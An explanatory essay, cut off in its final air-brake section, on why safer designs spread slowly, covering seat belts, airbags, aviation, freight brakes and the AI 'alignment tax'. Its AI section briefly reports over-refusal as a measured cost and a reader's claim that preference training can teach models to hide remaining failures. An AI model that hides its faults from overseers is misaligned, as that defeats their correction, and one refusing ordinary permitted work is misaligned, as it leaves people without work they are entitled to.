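# How safer designs come to be adopted in engineered systems and in AI, and why it takes so long

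## What a safety-motivated architecture change is and how its delay is measured

A safety-motivated architecture change is a change to a system's basic structure, meaning its parts and how they depend on one another, that engineers make to reduce the harm the system can do. Railways, cars, aircraft, chemical plants and software have all gone through such changes, and the safer design often existed for years or decades before most of the industry adopted it. The adoption delay is the time from the first workable proposal of a design to its general use. It depends on who pays for the change, who else has to change at the same time, how much existing equipment stands in the way and who has the authority to decide. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face proposals for safer designs, and most of the evidence on how such proposals fare comes from the older industries.

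An add-on safeguard, by contrast, is a protective device or check that engineers attach to a system without changing its basic structure. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, illustrates the difference with a lawn mower. A rotary mower cuts with a sharp blade that spins at high speed. A "dead man" switch, which disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle, is an add-on safeguard. The blade is as sharp as before, so the operator's foot is safe only as long as the switch works. Using a string trimmer instead is an architecture change, because the trimmer cuts grass with a whirling cord and has no blade.

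Hendershot, a chemical engineer, sorts protections into four groups. Inherent protections remove the hazard or shrink it until its consequences are tolerable. Passive ones work by being there, like the deck that covers a mower's blade. Active ones have to detect a danger and respond to it, and procedural ones rely on people, such as an operator who remembers to wear steel-toed shoes. He considers inherent protections usually the most reliable, followed by passive, active and procedural ones. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, recommends keeping less of the dangerous material on site, or using a safer one, because "what you don't have, can't leak". He says plant designers usually find the hazards and then add equipment to control them. The AIChE, the American professional body for chemical engineers, counts a protection as inherent only if nobody can defeat it without changing the process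 itself. Fire insulation fails that test because it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back.

A structural change makes a system safer only with respect to a particular hazard. Hendershot gives the example of a plant that replaces a flammable, toxic solvent with supercritical carbon dioxide. This removes the fire risk, but the new process needs high pressure and temperature, which create other dangers.

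In AI, people commonly use "architecture" for the internal design of a model, but engineers can change the structure of an AI system at three levels:

- the model's internal design, which means the components of the network and the paths by which information passes between them;
- training, which shapes the model's behaviour through data and through the scoring of its attempts, and which can produce very different behaviour from the same network layout;
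- the system around the model, including the tools it can use, the files and networks it can reach and the actions that need a person's approval.

A filter that blocks a chatbot's dangerous answers is an add-on safeguard because it leaves the model, its training and its permissions unchanged.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that choices about the model or algorithm cannot by themselves make an AI system safe, because accidents also arise from the way people and institutions use it. One of his cases is a Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car's Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature, did not brake for a truck crossing the highway, and the driver died. US investigators found that the system could not identify the crossing truck and that its design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. Dobbe suggests that the manufacturer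 could rebuild the vision system to detect such trucks, which would change the model, or confine the feature to situations where a vision error cannot create a hazard, which would change only the system around it. This choice probably affects the delay too, because a company can often restrict what a system is allowed to do through a software update, while a new internal design usually requires training a new model.

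### From invention to general use

A design can exist for a long time with hardly anybody using it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention produces a new AI method, innovation turns it into a product, adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use it, and diffusion is the wider social process by which adoption rises. For a safety design, the most useful date after invention is the date of first use, when somebody first relies on it outside a test.

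Kletz gives a case in which these events did not happen together. Higee is a compact rotating machine for distillation and similar operations, meant to replace much bulkier equipment and hold a smaller amount of hazardous liquid. It worked, but around 1991, when Kletz was writing, very few units were running, most of those did something other than distillation, and even the company that invented it had barely adopted it.

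The adoption delay divides into four stages:

1. Proposal to working version: engineers have to show that the idea functions.
2. Working version to first adopter: one organisation has to decide to rely on it.
3. First adopter to mandate or standard. A mandate is a legal requirement to adopt a design or to achieve a stated safety function; a standard is an agreed technical specification, which need not have the force of law.
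4. Mandate to completion: the remaining organisations comply, and the design reaches the places where it is meant to work.

Some designs go through the stages out of order. The dual master cylinder splits a vehicle's hydraulic brakes into two circuits, so that a leak in one leaves the other working. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that every new American pickup, van and sport utility vehicle had one from model year 1967. The federal brake standard did not cover those vehicles until September 1983, about sixteen years later.

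### The three-point seat belt

Few safety designs have as complete a record as the three-point seat belt, which joins a lap strap and a diagonal chest strap. Any seat belt is strictly an add-on safeguard, since the car around it stays the same, but joining the two straps was a structural change to the belt itself, and it had a large effect. Kahane reports that in cars with a separate shoulder belt, only about 15 to 25 percent of lap-belt wearers also put on the shoulder belt. With the joined belt, nearly everybody who buckled up wore both.

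The starting date is open to argument. According to Volvo, American doctors were calling for seat belts in cars in the 1930s, and variants of the three-point belt existed before Nils Bohlin joined the company in the late 1950s. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* confirms that the office hesitated over his patent because of these earlier variants. Bohlin's version anchored the straps low beside the seat, in a V shape that stayed in position under load. The stage from proposal to working version took a couple of years at most if counted from his arrival at Volvo, but more than twenty if counted from the doctors' demands.

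The next stage took almost no time, because the inventor worked for Volvo, the first adopter. On 13 August 1959 Volvo delivered a car with three-point belts as standard equipment to a dealer in Kristianstad, Sweden. The company let anyone use the patented design for free, so licence fees cannot explain any later delay in adoption.

An American mandate took another fourteen years. When Volvo brought the belt to the United States in 1963, state legislatures were already passing laws for the older lap belt. The first federal standard, effective in January 1968, required lap belts, and added shoulder belts in front only where a lap belt alone would let a test dummy reach the frame above the windshield. Manufacturers could keep the two straps separate, and the American ones did. Volkswagen made three-point belts standard that year, and apparently Audi, BMW and Mercedes did too. According to Kahane,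 the share of new cars with three-point belts in the outer front seats rose from 0.65 percent in model year 1967 to 14 percent in 1968 and 28 percent in 1969. It stayed between 25 and 28 percent for the next four model years, which suggests that the companies willing to adopt the belt voluntarily had already done so. NHTSA required three-point belts (or automatic protection) from 1 September 1973, and the share rose from 26 percent to 100 percent in one model year.

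After the mandate, all new cars had three-point belts in the front seats almost immediately, although older cars without them left the road slowly. In the 1980s, however, NHTSA required protection that worked without any action by the occupant, and many manufacturers responded with automatic two-point belts. By model year 1991, only 59 percent of new cars had three-point belts in front. The share returned to 100 percent in 1997, after experience had favoured manual three-point belts combined with air bags.

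None of this got more people to wear seat belts. The 1973 rule had required an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the front occupants had fastened their belts, but NHTSA dropped that requirement in October 1974 and replaced it with a warning of four to eight seconds. Surveys found 19 percent of drivers wearing a belt in 1976 and only 11 percent between 1979 and 1982, when nearly every new car had the better design. The first US state law requiring people to wear belts took effect in New York on 1 December 1984. Use rose from 14 percent that year to 42 percent in 1987, as 29 states introduced such laws, and then to 49 percent in 1990 and 86 percent in 2012. Most states had laws by 1990, so the later gains came more from enforcement and long publicity campaigns than from new laws. The figures cover seat belts in general, and the earlier and later ones are not directly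 comparable because the surveys up to 1991 observed drivers in 19 cities, while those from 1994 observed front-seat occupants nationwide.

| What counts as adoption in the United States | Date | Years after August 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Available: Volvo sells cars with the belt | 1963 | 4 |
| Fitted: all new cars have it in the outer front seats | September 1973 | 14 |
| Fitted: federal rule covers the outer rear seats of cars | December 1989 | 30 |
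| Used: more than half of drivers wear a belt | 1991 | 32 |
| Fitted: federal rule covers the middle rear seat | September 2005 | 46 |
| Used: 86 percent of front-seat occupants wear a belt | 2012 | 53 |

A claim that the seat belt "took" some number of years means little unless we know which of these rows it refers to. AI adoption figures also depend on what is measured. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that use came to between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours. For a safer AI design, the equivalent measures would be whether a developer offers it, whether products ship with it switched on, and how much of the work is done with it.

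### Limits of the historical evidence

Histories of safer designs mostly cover designs that were adopted. Kahane evaluates technologies that manufacturers put into vehicles, so his tables omit ideas that no manufacturer built. His account of the belt rules also leaves out proposals that NHTSA cancelled or changed before they took effect. Disasters leave more records than ordinary improvements do. The cases in *Safety Improvements over the Years*, which come from transport, industry and society, often followed serious problems, and the chapter offers them as examples, not as an overall picture.

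Designs that companies adopted quietly are hard to find. When Kletz had a librarian search for "inherently safer design", the search returned few results, mainly his own papers. He observes that indexers tend to miss abstract concepts. If a change to a pump causes a fire, for example, they will list "pump" and "fire" but perhaps not "modification". One of his own examples comes from a company's anniversary publication of 1923. Until the 1870s, workers making sodium carbonate had to open a manhole at the top of a column and tip in solid lime, and ammonia vapour could escape each time. Ludwig Mond, a founder of the company, suggested pumping in a liquid mixture of lime instead. Kletz mentions no disaster prompting the change.

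Leaving out rejected designs makes the typical delay look too short, because a design that nobody adopts is delayed indefinitely. Leaving out quiet adoptions has the opposite effect, and also makes disasters look more necessary for adoption than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so an average over the famous cases is not very reliable, though such cases can show how a particular delay came about.

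A delay counts as a failure only if the design was known at the time to be better, and the evidence for the three-point belt built up gradually. Volvo ran crash tests before its American launch in 1963. In 1967 it presented data on a year of collisions involving its cars in Sweden, and put the reduction in injuries at about 50 to 60 percent. Both studies came from a company that was promoting the belt. The first large American analysis, which NHTSA ran in 1974 and 1975, put the reduction in moderate and more serious injuries at 57 percent, but by then the mandate was already in force. Earlier American studies of lap belts had given estimates from 35 to 78 percent, partly because people who buckle up also tend to drive more carefully. If the delay is measured from Volvo's 1967 collision data, the avoidable part of the wait for a federal rule is about six years instead of fourteen. That may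 be too generous to the other manufacturers, because they could have run their own crash tests and because field data on a design are bound to be scarce while few companies fit it.

Dobbe describes hindsight bias in accident investigations as a focus on what an operator did wrong rather than on what was logical in the circumstances. Hindsight can bias judgments about slow adopters in the same way, because some devices that looked like improvements did not make people safer, or did not at first. Hendershot notes that early air bags seriously injured and sometimes killed small people, usually women and children, in collisions that would probably not have hurt them badly otherwise. Manufacturers later made the bags less forceful. NHTSA evaluated the locks added to two-door cars to stop the front seat backs from folding forward in a crash, and found no measurable overall effect on deaths or injuries.

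## Certain costs and uncertain, shared benefits

Companies often have sound financial reasons for adopting a safer design slowly. The company pays the full cost, most of it at the start. The benefit comes later, if the design works at all, and much of it goes to people outside the company, such as customers who avoid an injury and insurers who avoid a claim. Managers can therefore agree that a design is better for the public and still expect to lose money on it.

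### The adopter's calculation

Suppose that adopting a design costs a firm *C*, and that the design has a probability *p* of working. If it works, it brings a total benefit *B*, of which the firm receives a share *s*. A firm that looks only at its own accounts adopts if

*p* × *s* × *B* > *C*

The change is worth making for society as a whole whenever *p* × *B* is greater than *C*. Many designs that meet this condition are still not worthwhile for the firm.

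Suppose a design is certain to work, costs a firm 10 and brings a total benefit of 30, of which the firm receives 20 percent. The firm would pay 10 to gain 6, so it declines, although adoption would leave society 20 better off. If a government fines firms 5 for not adopting, the firm adopts, because it loses only 4 by doing so. Doubt about the design makes a larger fine necessary. If the design has only an even chance of working, the firm's expected benefit falls from 6 to 3, so the fine has to exceed 7, while society's expected net benefit falls from 20 to 5.

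Competition can make adoption harder still. Imagine two firms that both face these numbers (with a design that is certain to work), and suppose that a firm adopting alone has to raise its price and loses business worth 3 to its rival. Each firm's result then depends on what the other does:

| | Rival adopts | Rival declines |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts | −4 | −7 |
| Firm declines | +3 | 0 |

The firm is better off by 7 if it declines to adopt, whatever its rival does, so the fine of 5 is no longer enough to make it adopt. The effect reverses if buyers want the safer product. If business worth 5 moves to a firm that adopts alone, that firm gains 1 overall. Its rival loses 5 by not adopting and only 4 by adopting too, so both firms adopt without any fine.

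A firm may also delay because waiting is worth more than adopting now. Suppose its share of the benefit is 18, the cost is still 10 and the design has a 60 percent chance of working. Adopting today gains the firm 0.8 on average (0.6 × 18 − 10). But if a rival's experience will show within a year whether the design works, the firm can wait and pay the 10 only if it does. Even if the firm loses a tenth of the benefit by waiting, waiting is worth about 3.7 (0.6 × (16.2 − 10)). The rival can make the same calculation, and if both wait, neither learns whether the design works.

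The numbers are invented, and real firms seldom know *p* or *B* precisely. But the calculation shows which quantities a regulator, insurer or customer would have to change.

### Airbags in the United States

American regulators and carmakers argued about airbags for almost thirty years, and the costs and benefits on each side shifted several times. An airbag, like a seat belt, is an add-on safeguard, but carmakers weigh it as they would an architecture change. When a sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash, it inflates a bag from the steering column or dashboard, and the bag then quickly deflates. Airbags appealed to NHTSA because they work without any action by the occupant, and few people wore seat belts at the time.

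NHTSA published its first notice on airbags on 2 July 1969. About 60 rulemaking notices followed over the next fourteen years, according to Justice White's 1983 Supreme Court opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, a case that arose from the dispute over the rules. A 1972 rule required automatic protection for everyone in the front seats of cars built after August 1975, using either airbags or automatic belts, which stay attached to the door and close around the occupant. Chrysler challenged the requirement in court. The judges upheld it in principle but told NHTSA to specify its test dummies more exactly, and the deadline slipped.

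The Supreme Court later wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" for nearly a decade. In December 1976 William Coleman, the Secretary of Transportation, suspended the requirement for automatic protection. He found it technically and economically feasible but expected the public to resist it, so he proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars instead. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the trial unnecessary and reinstated the requirement in 1977, with all new cars to comply by model year 1984. NHTSA estimated at the time that automatic protection could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

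In 1981, under a new president and with the car industry in financial difficulty, NHTSA rescinded the rule before it took effect. The agency still considered the technology effective, but the carmakers' plans had changed. In 1977 NHTSA had assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags and 40 percent automatic belts. By 1981 the carmakers planned to comply by putting automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off, which would have removed much of the rule's benefit. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer justify a cost of about $1 billion. A year earlier it had expected automatic protection to save 9,000 lives annually once every car had it. On that estimate, $1 billion works out at about $110,000 for each life saved in a single year.

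State Farm, an insurance company, and an association of other insurers sued NHTSA. Insurers pay for injuries, so safer cars save them money, but the carmaker gets none of those savings. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the rescission was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without adequate reasons. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags. Five of them also thought it had dismissed the detachable belts too quickly. In Volkswagen Rabbits with automatic belts, 84 percent of occupants had worn them, compared with 34 percent in Rabbits with manual belts. NHTSA had objected that the Rabbits with automatic belts would not start with the belt undone and that their buyers were not typical. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the other four justices, found this objection reasonable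 and added that a new administration may weigh costs and public resistance differently from the last one.

The ruling sent the question back to the Department of Transportation, which in 1984 again required automatic protection and again let manufacturers choose the type. The requirement was phased in over four years from 1 September 1986, according to the Justice Department. Many manufacturers chose automatic belts at first, but some made airbags standard and found that customers liked them. Seat-belt laws, published crash ratings and public campaigns had made buyers more interested in safety, and Chrysler advertised its airbags widely. By model year 1990, driver airbags were standard on 23 percent of car and light-truck model lines, according to IIHS's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012), a bulletin from an insurer-funded American research body. Carmakers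 that already fitted airbags had less reason to fight a law requiring them, since it would impose the same cost on their competitors. Congress passed such a law in 1991, and from 1 September 1998 every new car and light truck had to have airbags, twenty-nine years after the first notice.

The benefit turned out to be large, though smaller than the early estimates. In 2000 NHTSA expected airbags to save more than 3,200 lives a year once all cars and light trucks had them, or about 2,400 if 85 percent of people wore seat belts. The 1977 and 1980 estimates covered automatic belts as well as airbags and were made when few people wore seat belts, so the difference does not show that NHTSA misjudged the airbag. The benefit of one safety device depends on which others people already use, and that can change while regulators are still arguing.

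### The children killed by early airbags

Carmakers had warned for years, correctly, that an airbag could injure someone sitting too close to it. A bag has to fill before the occupant reaches it, so it comes out fastest and hits hardest at the beginning. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) reports that airbags had killed 158 people by 1 April 2000, mostly in low-speed crashes that the victims would probably have survived without serious injury. Ninety-two were children, including 18 infants in rear-facing seats, which put the baby's head right next to the dashboard. Nearly all the older children were unrestrained, and many had slid forward when the driver braked.

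Over roughly the same period airbags saved an estimated 5,303 people. They saved about 75 people for each one they killed on the driver's side, but about eight for each one they killed on the passenger's side, where they saved 807 and killed 98. Almost all of those killed on the passenger's side were children.

NHTSA had discussed the danger in its 1977 rule. In 1981 Minicars, one of its research contractors, reported that it had built and successfully tested devices to protect children near the dashboard, including inflators that could fill the bag in two stages. The Department of Transportation listed these and other remedies in 1984, and cited the lack of experience with them as one reason for not making airbags compulsory. Neither the 1984 rule nor the 1993 rule that put Congress's mandate into effect required any of them. Cars had to pass a 30 mph crash test with dummies the size of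 an average man, and could do so without any protection for a child close to the bag. The remedies mostly did not reach new cars until the late 1990s, more than fifteen years after Minicars reported its tests.

The government responded to the danger from airbags in stages. NHTSA warned parents in 1991 not to put rear-facing seats in front of an airbag, before any infant had died. It required labels in 1993 and issued a stronger warning in 1995, after several children had been killed. In March 1997 it temporarily allowed an easier test so that manufacturers could quickly make airbags less forceful. In model year 1998, pressure rose 14 percent more slowly than the year before in a typical passenger airbag and 22 percent more slowly in a driver's airbag. Over their first 27 months on the road, 1998 vehicles had 0.48 airbag deaths per million registered vehicles, 66 percent below the rate of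 1.43 for 1996 and 1997 vehicles. Parents contributed to this drop by putting more young children in the back seat. Among infants and toddlers travelling in cars with passenger airbags, the share in the back rose from about 70 percent in 1995 to about 90 percent in 1999.

Congress ordered a more thorough redesign in 1998. The rule that followed in 2000 added tests with dummies representing infants, young children and small women. Manufacturers could pass with an airbag that switched off when a child was in the seat or one that inflated more gently. By 2012 NHTSA knew of no confirmed child death from an airbag in any vehicle of model year 2004 or later, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NHTSA Extending Air Bag Deactivation Rule* (2012).

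These deaths are a strong argument for caution with new safety devices. Other industries had similar experiences, including the railways, where trials exposed faults in early freight brakes. But the deaths are a weaker argument for the long delay before the mandate, which did little to make the airbags of the early 1990s safer for children. Even Coleman's trial would probably have missed the problem, because at the death rate of the 1996 and 1997 vehicles, there would have been only about one death among 500,000 cars in 27 months. Laboratory tests had revealed the danger by 1981, and a mandate that required tests with child-sized dummies would probably have saved more children than further waiting.

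Regulators can also change a design cautiously. In 2000 NHTSA had to choose a speed for its crash test with unbelted dummies. A higher speed might have protected unbelted adults better in severe crashes, but it might also have led manufacturers to make air bags more forceful again. NHTSA chose the lower of two proposed speeds, 25 mph, because it involved less uncertainty for the people most at risk. The choice was provisional, and NHTSA planned several years of research before making a final decision.

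### Evidence that comes before or after adoption

Anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control show that carmakers do not always wait for evidence. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. Stability control extends this technology by braking individual wheels to stop a skid. Carmakers sold anti-lock brakes before anybody knew how they affected fatal crashes. Early research did not show a safety benefit, and NHTSA never required them on cars, according to IIHS. Stability control looked promising in early studies, and NHTSA eventually required it.

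The technology with the weaker evidence spread at least as fast at first:

| | Anti-lock brakes | Stability control |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously available from model year | 1985 | 1995 |
| Standard on new model lines five years later | 17% | 10% |
| Optional on new model lines five years later | 12% | 4% |
| Standard on new model lines in 2010 | 99% | 91% |
| Standard or optional on registered vehicles in 2010 | 88% | 27% |

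The first four rows count model lines rather than cars sold. They exaggerate early adoption because new features usually appear first on luxury cars that sell in small numbers. The last row mostly reflects the ten-year head start of anti-lock brakes. Still, carmakers clearly did not need proof that anti-lock brakes reduced crashes before fitting them to nearly every new car. Drivers could understand what the brakes were supposed to do, and carmakers can charge for a feature that customers want, whether or not it saves lives.

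Customer demand for a safer design increases the firm's share of the benefit. Good evidence only makes it more certain that the design works, and a firm that receives almost none of the benefit has little reason to adopt even a proven design. Evidence seems to matter more to regulators, who have to justify imposing a cost on everyone. These conclusions rest on only two cases, anti-lock brakes and stability control, and stability control was probably easier to introduce because many cars already had the anti-lock brakes it builds on.

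### Lawsuits over the older version

Manufacturers often fear that improving a product will expose them to lawsuits over the version they have already sold. Someone injured by the old version can point to the safer one as evidence that the company could have built a safer product from the start. This fear raises the expected cost of adopting a safer design, especially for established companies. If an improvement raises the expected legal cost of each older unit by $5, a manufacturer with a million of them in use faces an extra $5 million in expected costs, which a newcomer with no older units would avoid.

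Courts can also encourage adoption. A company that knows of a safer design and doesn't use it may have to pay damages, which work like the fine of 5 in the example. Whether liability speeds up or slows down adoption therefore depends on which risk the company's lawyers consider greater, and this probably varies between industries.

In commercial aviation the deterrent was weak, at least by the industry's own account. Cosgrove (1994), in *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, writes that aircraft companies improve their products mainly to protect their reputation and the public's trust. He worked for Boeing, so he had an interest in presenting the industry this way. He also quotes a 1975 letter in which an aircraft manufacturer urged its engineers to keep communicating about safety problems and design changes, in writing where necessary, despite the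 prospect of litigation. The company periodically reissued the letter, which suggests that the worry persisted.

### Downer's argument from airliners

The sociologist John Downer makes a more general case for changing designs slowly. He argues that airliners are extraordinarily reliable because their designs change little. Tests and calculations cannot establish that a new aircraft will fail as rarely as today's airliners do, so manufacturers rely on long experience with similar aircraft and correct the faults that appear in service. A major design change makes some of that experience irrelevant.

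He has a good point about testing. Regulators require manufacturers to show that the chance of a failure that destroys the aircraft is at most one in a billion per hour of flight. One Boeing 737 that Cosgrove discusses flew 35,496 hours between 1969 and 1988. About 28,000 aircraft would each have to fly that long to accumulate a billion hours.

The aircraft industry's habits also fit the argument. New ideas have to "earn their way" onto an aircraft, as Cosgrove puts it, by showing a benefit and then passing component tests, followed by ground and flight tests. Designers study the delays, faults and accidents of earlier models. In the early 1990s a new aircraft took four to five years from the decision to build it to certification, about a year longer than two decades before. Early innovators could also suffer badly. The British de Havilland Comet, the first jetliner in commercial service,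 was five years ahead of its competitors, but it had several catastrophic accidents and was grounded. By waiting, Boeing and Douglas were able to learn from the Comet's failures, and they took most of the market.

But the Comet's successors departed from earlier designs in some respects. The change from propellers to jets, from about 1958, made flying much safer. Boeing and Douglas also built fail-safe features into their aircraft, and manufacturers came to design structures so that if one element breaks, another carries the load. This was a change in architecture, and some of the industry's long experience since then is with its results. Better weather forecasting, air traffic control and pilot training also reduced accidents, so stable designs cannot explain the whole improvement.

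An unchanged design can become riskier as it ages. In 1988, an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off a 737 that had flown 35,496 hours. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than any other 737, and was well past its intended service life. Investigators blamed the airline for failing to detect fatigue damage. Until then, the industry had assumed that an aircraft could fly indefinitely with proper inspection. Afterwards, it began to replace parts at regular intervals because its past experience did not cover aircraft this old.

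Downer's argument is therefore strongest for a mature design with a very low accident rate and a long service record. It gives much less reason to keep a design that fails often, or whose main hazard is already understood. A young industry such as AI has no decades-long record with a stable design to lose, although its developers have some experience of how their current systems fail.

### The alignment tax

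The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the usual name in AI for the extra resources needed, or the performance lost, when a developer makes a system safe rather than leaving it unsafe. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, counts developers' time and computing power as well as money. It describes one extreme in which there is no tax, so a developer has no reason to release an unsafe system, and another in which the tax is so high that a safe system is useless, so the developer has to choose between an unsafe system and none. According to the entry, reality is probably in between.

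Researchers use the term "safety tax" for quite different things. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety training method for models that reason step by step, compares a model's reasoning score before and after the training and calls any drop the safety tax. If the score stays the same or rises, the tax is zero. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) uses the term for how much higher a model's refusal rate is on sensitive questions than on harmless ones. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other. A business would want to know both, as well as costs that neither covers, such as slower responses or a later release.

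Whether a company invests in safety also depends on how far ahead it counts the costs. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines an alignment tax as a safety investment that a company expects to reduce its profits over the next 3 to 12 months. By this definition, an investment that loses money for a year and then pays for itself is still a tax, and a company that plans only a year ahead will turn it down.

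Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes between getting developers to pay the tax and reducing it. For the first, the EA Forum entry on the subject mentions persuading individual developers and helping groups of them to coordinate. Coordination addresses the problem in the two-firm table, where a firm that adopts alone loses business to its rival. Reducing the tax means either putting more work into kinds of AI that are easier to make safe or making existing kinds easier to align. In the single-firm example, the firm would adopt without a fine if the cost fell from 10 to below 6.

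Reducing the tax doesn't require anyone to force or persuade a competitor, but it favours some designs over others. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to introduce and does little harm to a model's general abilities. Its technique adds artificially generated text to the data a model first learns from, and requires no new algorithm or architecture. The paper reports only a marginal effect on general abilities. A design that requires a new kind of network is at a disadvantage by this standard, even if it would be safer, because developers would have to rebuild their training process before they could find out whether it was.

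Some researchers think the tax can be negative, meaning that a safety technique makes the system better at its job. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay on LessWrong, gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an early example. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The answers became less toxic and much more useful, and the leading AI companies adopted the method. The essay attributes the adoption more to competition than to concern about catastrophic risks. If that is right, the method spread the way airbags did once they helped to sell cars.

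Readers of the essay objected that the example combines two kinds of training. People reward both helpful and harmless answers, and most of the commercial gain may come from rewarding helpfulness. One commenter suspected that training for helpfulness alone would lose no capability and might even add some, because users regularly complain about refusals. On this view the safety training still has a positive tax, and customers accept it only because it comes with the helpfulness training. Another reader argued that the method makes safety worse, since it teaches models to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad and can hide the remaining failures. According to the essay, the method is imperfect and won't be enough for much more advanced systems, but some other safety technique could still turn out to be the cheapest way to improve a model.

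The objection about packaging seems strong to the extent that a developer can separate safety from performance. A company can train a model to be helpful without training it to refuse dangerous requests, just as a carmaker could fit an airbag without the two-stage inflator. If the same mechanism produced both safety and performance, the company could not remove one and keep the other. The essay describes designs of this kind, such as systems that consider other people's interests when they plan, as a hope and a research direction, not as something that already works.

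The evidence on current models does not settle how much usefulness a model has to lose to become safer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, finds that safety training can change reasoning and usefulness under particular methods and tests. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together, and finds no basis for assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

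## Changes that work only when others make them too

Some safer designs, unlike airbags, are worth much less to a company that adopts them alone, because they have to work with equipment that other companies own. One example is the air brake on American freight trains. George Westinghouse first ran a train with air brakes in September 1868. Passenger trains changed over within about ten years, but freight trains took more than thirty.

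Before power brakes, brakemen stopped a train by walking along the roofs of the moving cars and turning a hand brake on each one. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a US government history, reports that as late as 1893, accidents of all kinds injured one trainman in nine and killed one in 115. Earlier inventors had tried to let the locomotive's driver brake the whole train. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers describes a system from 1862 that pulled a chain along the train, but it was expensive and worked on no more than five cars.

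### How the automatic air brake works

Westinghouse's first version was the straight-air brake. A steam-driven pump on the locomotive compressed air into a tank, and to stop the train the engineer let this air into a pipe that ran under all the cars. The air pushed a piston under each car, which pressed the brake shoes against the wheels. According to *A Life of George Westinghouse* (Prout, 1922), a passenger train going 30 miles an hour stopped in about 500 feet with this brake, but seldom in less than 1,600 feet with hand brakes. However, if the cars separated, the air escaped and the brakes stopped working.

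The automatic brake, which Westinghouse began to patent in 1872, reversed the role of the pressure. Each car now had its own small reservoir of compressed air and a "triple valve", which connected the reservoir, the train pipe and the brake cylinder that held the piston. It works as follows:

1. While the train is running, the pump keeps the pipe at 65 to 75 pounds per square inch. The triple valve lets air from the pipe fill the car's reservoir and leaves the brake cylinder open to the outside, so the brakes stay off.
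2. To stop, the engineer lets some air out of the pipe. The pressure in the reservoir is now higher than the pressure in the pipe, and the difference moves the triple valve. The valve closes the cylinder's outlet and lets air from the reservoir into the cylinder, which applies the brakes.
3. To release the brakes, the engineer raises the pressure in the pipe again. The valve moves back, the cylinder empties and the reservoir refills.

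If the train breaks in two, the pipe opens and loses pressure, so the brakes come on automatically in both parts.

The air brake changed the architecture of the whole train. Hand brakes had worked independently on each car, but a car's air brake worked only if the pipe ran unbroken to the locomotive, so each car depended on every car ahead of it.

### Why freight cars were different

By 1889, about 92 percent of passenger cars in the United States (23,540 of 25,665) and 95 percent of passenger locomotives had automatic air brakes, but fewer than 8 percent of freight cars did. The historian Steven Usselman takes these figures from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railroads, though his article swaps the two passenger percentages.

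Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, attributes much of the difference between freight and passenger trains in adopting air brakes to the way railroads exchanged freight cars. A loaded car might travel over several companies' lines before it came home. A railroad that put air brakes on its cars was therefore paying for equipment that often ran in other companies' trains, while its own trains filled up with other companies' cars that had no air brakes. Passenger trains did not have this problem. Usselman also mentions other influences, including the public campaign for railroad safety, the growing organisation of brakemen and technical faults in the brake.

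Several western railroads moved earlier. By 1885 the Union Pacific, the Central Pacific, the Northern Pacific, the Santa Fe and the Denver & Rio Grande had begun using air brakes on freight trains, and by 1891 the Northern Pacific had them on at least three-quarters of its freight cars. Usselman points out that common ownership made it easier for the western companies to act at the same time. Prout adds that they exchanged relatively few cars with other lines. But they also had steep mountain grades, where good brakes mattered more, and short, light trains, on which the brake worked better. Their early start is consistent with Usselman's explanation, but it does not show how much of the difference came from the exchange of cars.

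### The arithmetic of interdependence

Suppose railroads make up every freight train at random from a national pool of cars, and a share *p* of those cars have air brakes. The chance that all the cars in a 30-car train have them is *p*³⁰. If 90 percent of cars have air brakes, only about 4 percent of trains are fully equipped (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04).

| Share of cars with air brakes | 30-car trains fully equipped | 50-car trains fully equipped |
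|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.02% | less than 0.001% |
| 90% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 21% | 8% |
| 99% | 74% | 61% |

Nearly all the fully equipped trains appear at the very end of the changeover. Companies that adopt early pay as much per car as late adopters but wait much longer for the full benefit.

A single railroad faces the same problem if its trains include cars from other lines. Suppose it puts brakes on every car it owns, but one car in ten in its trains comes from a line that has none. Only 4 percent of its 30-car trains are then fully equipped. A railroad that runs only its own cars gets the full benefit once all of them have brakes.

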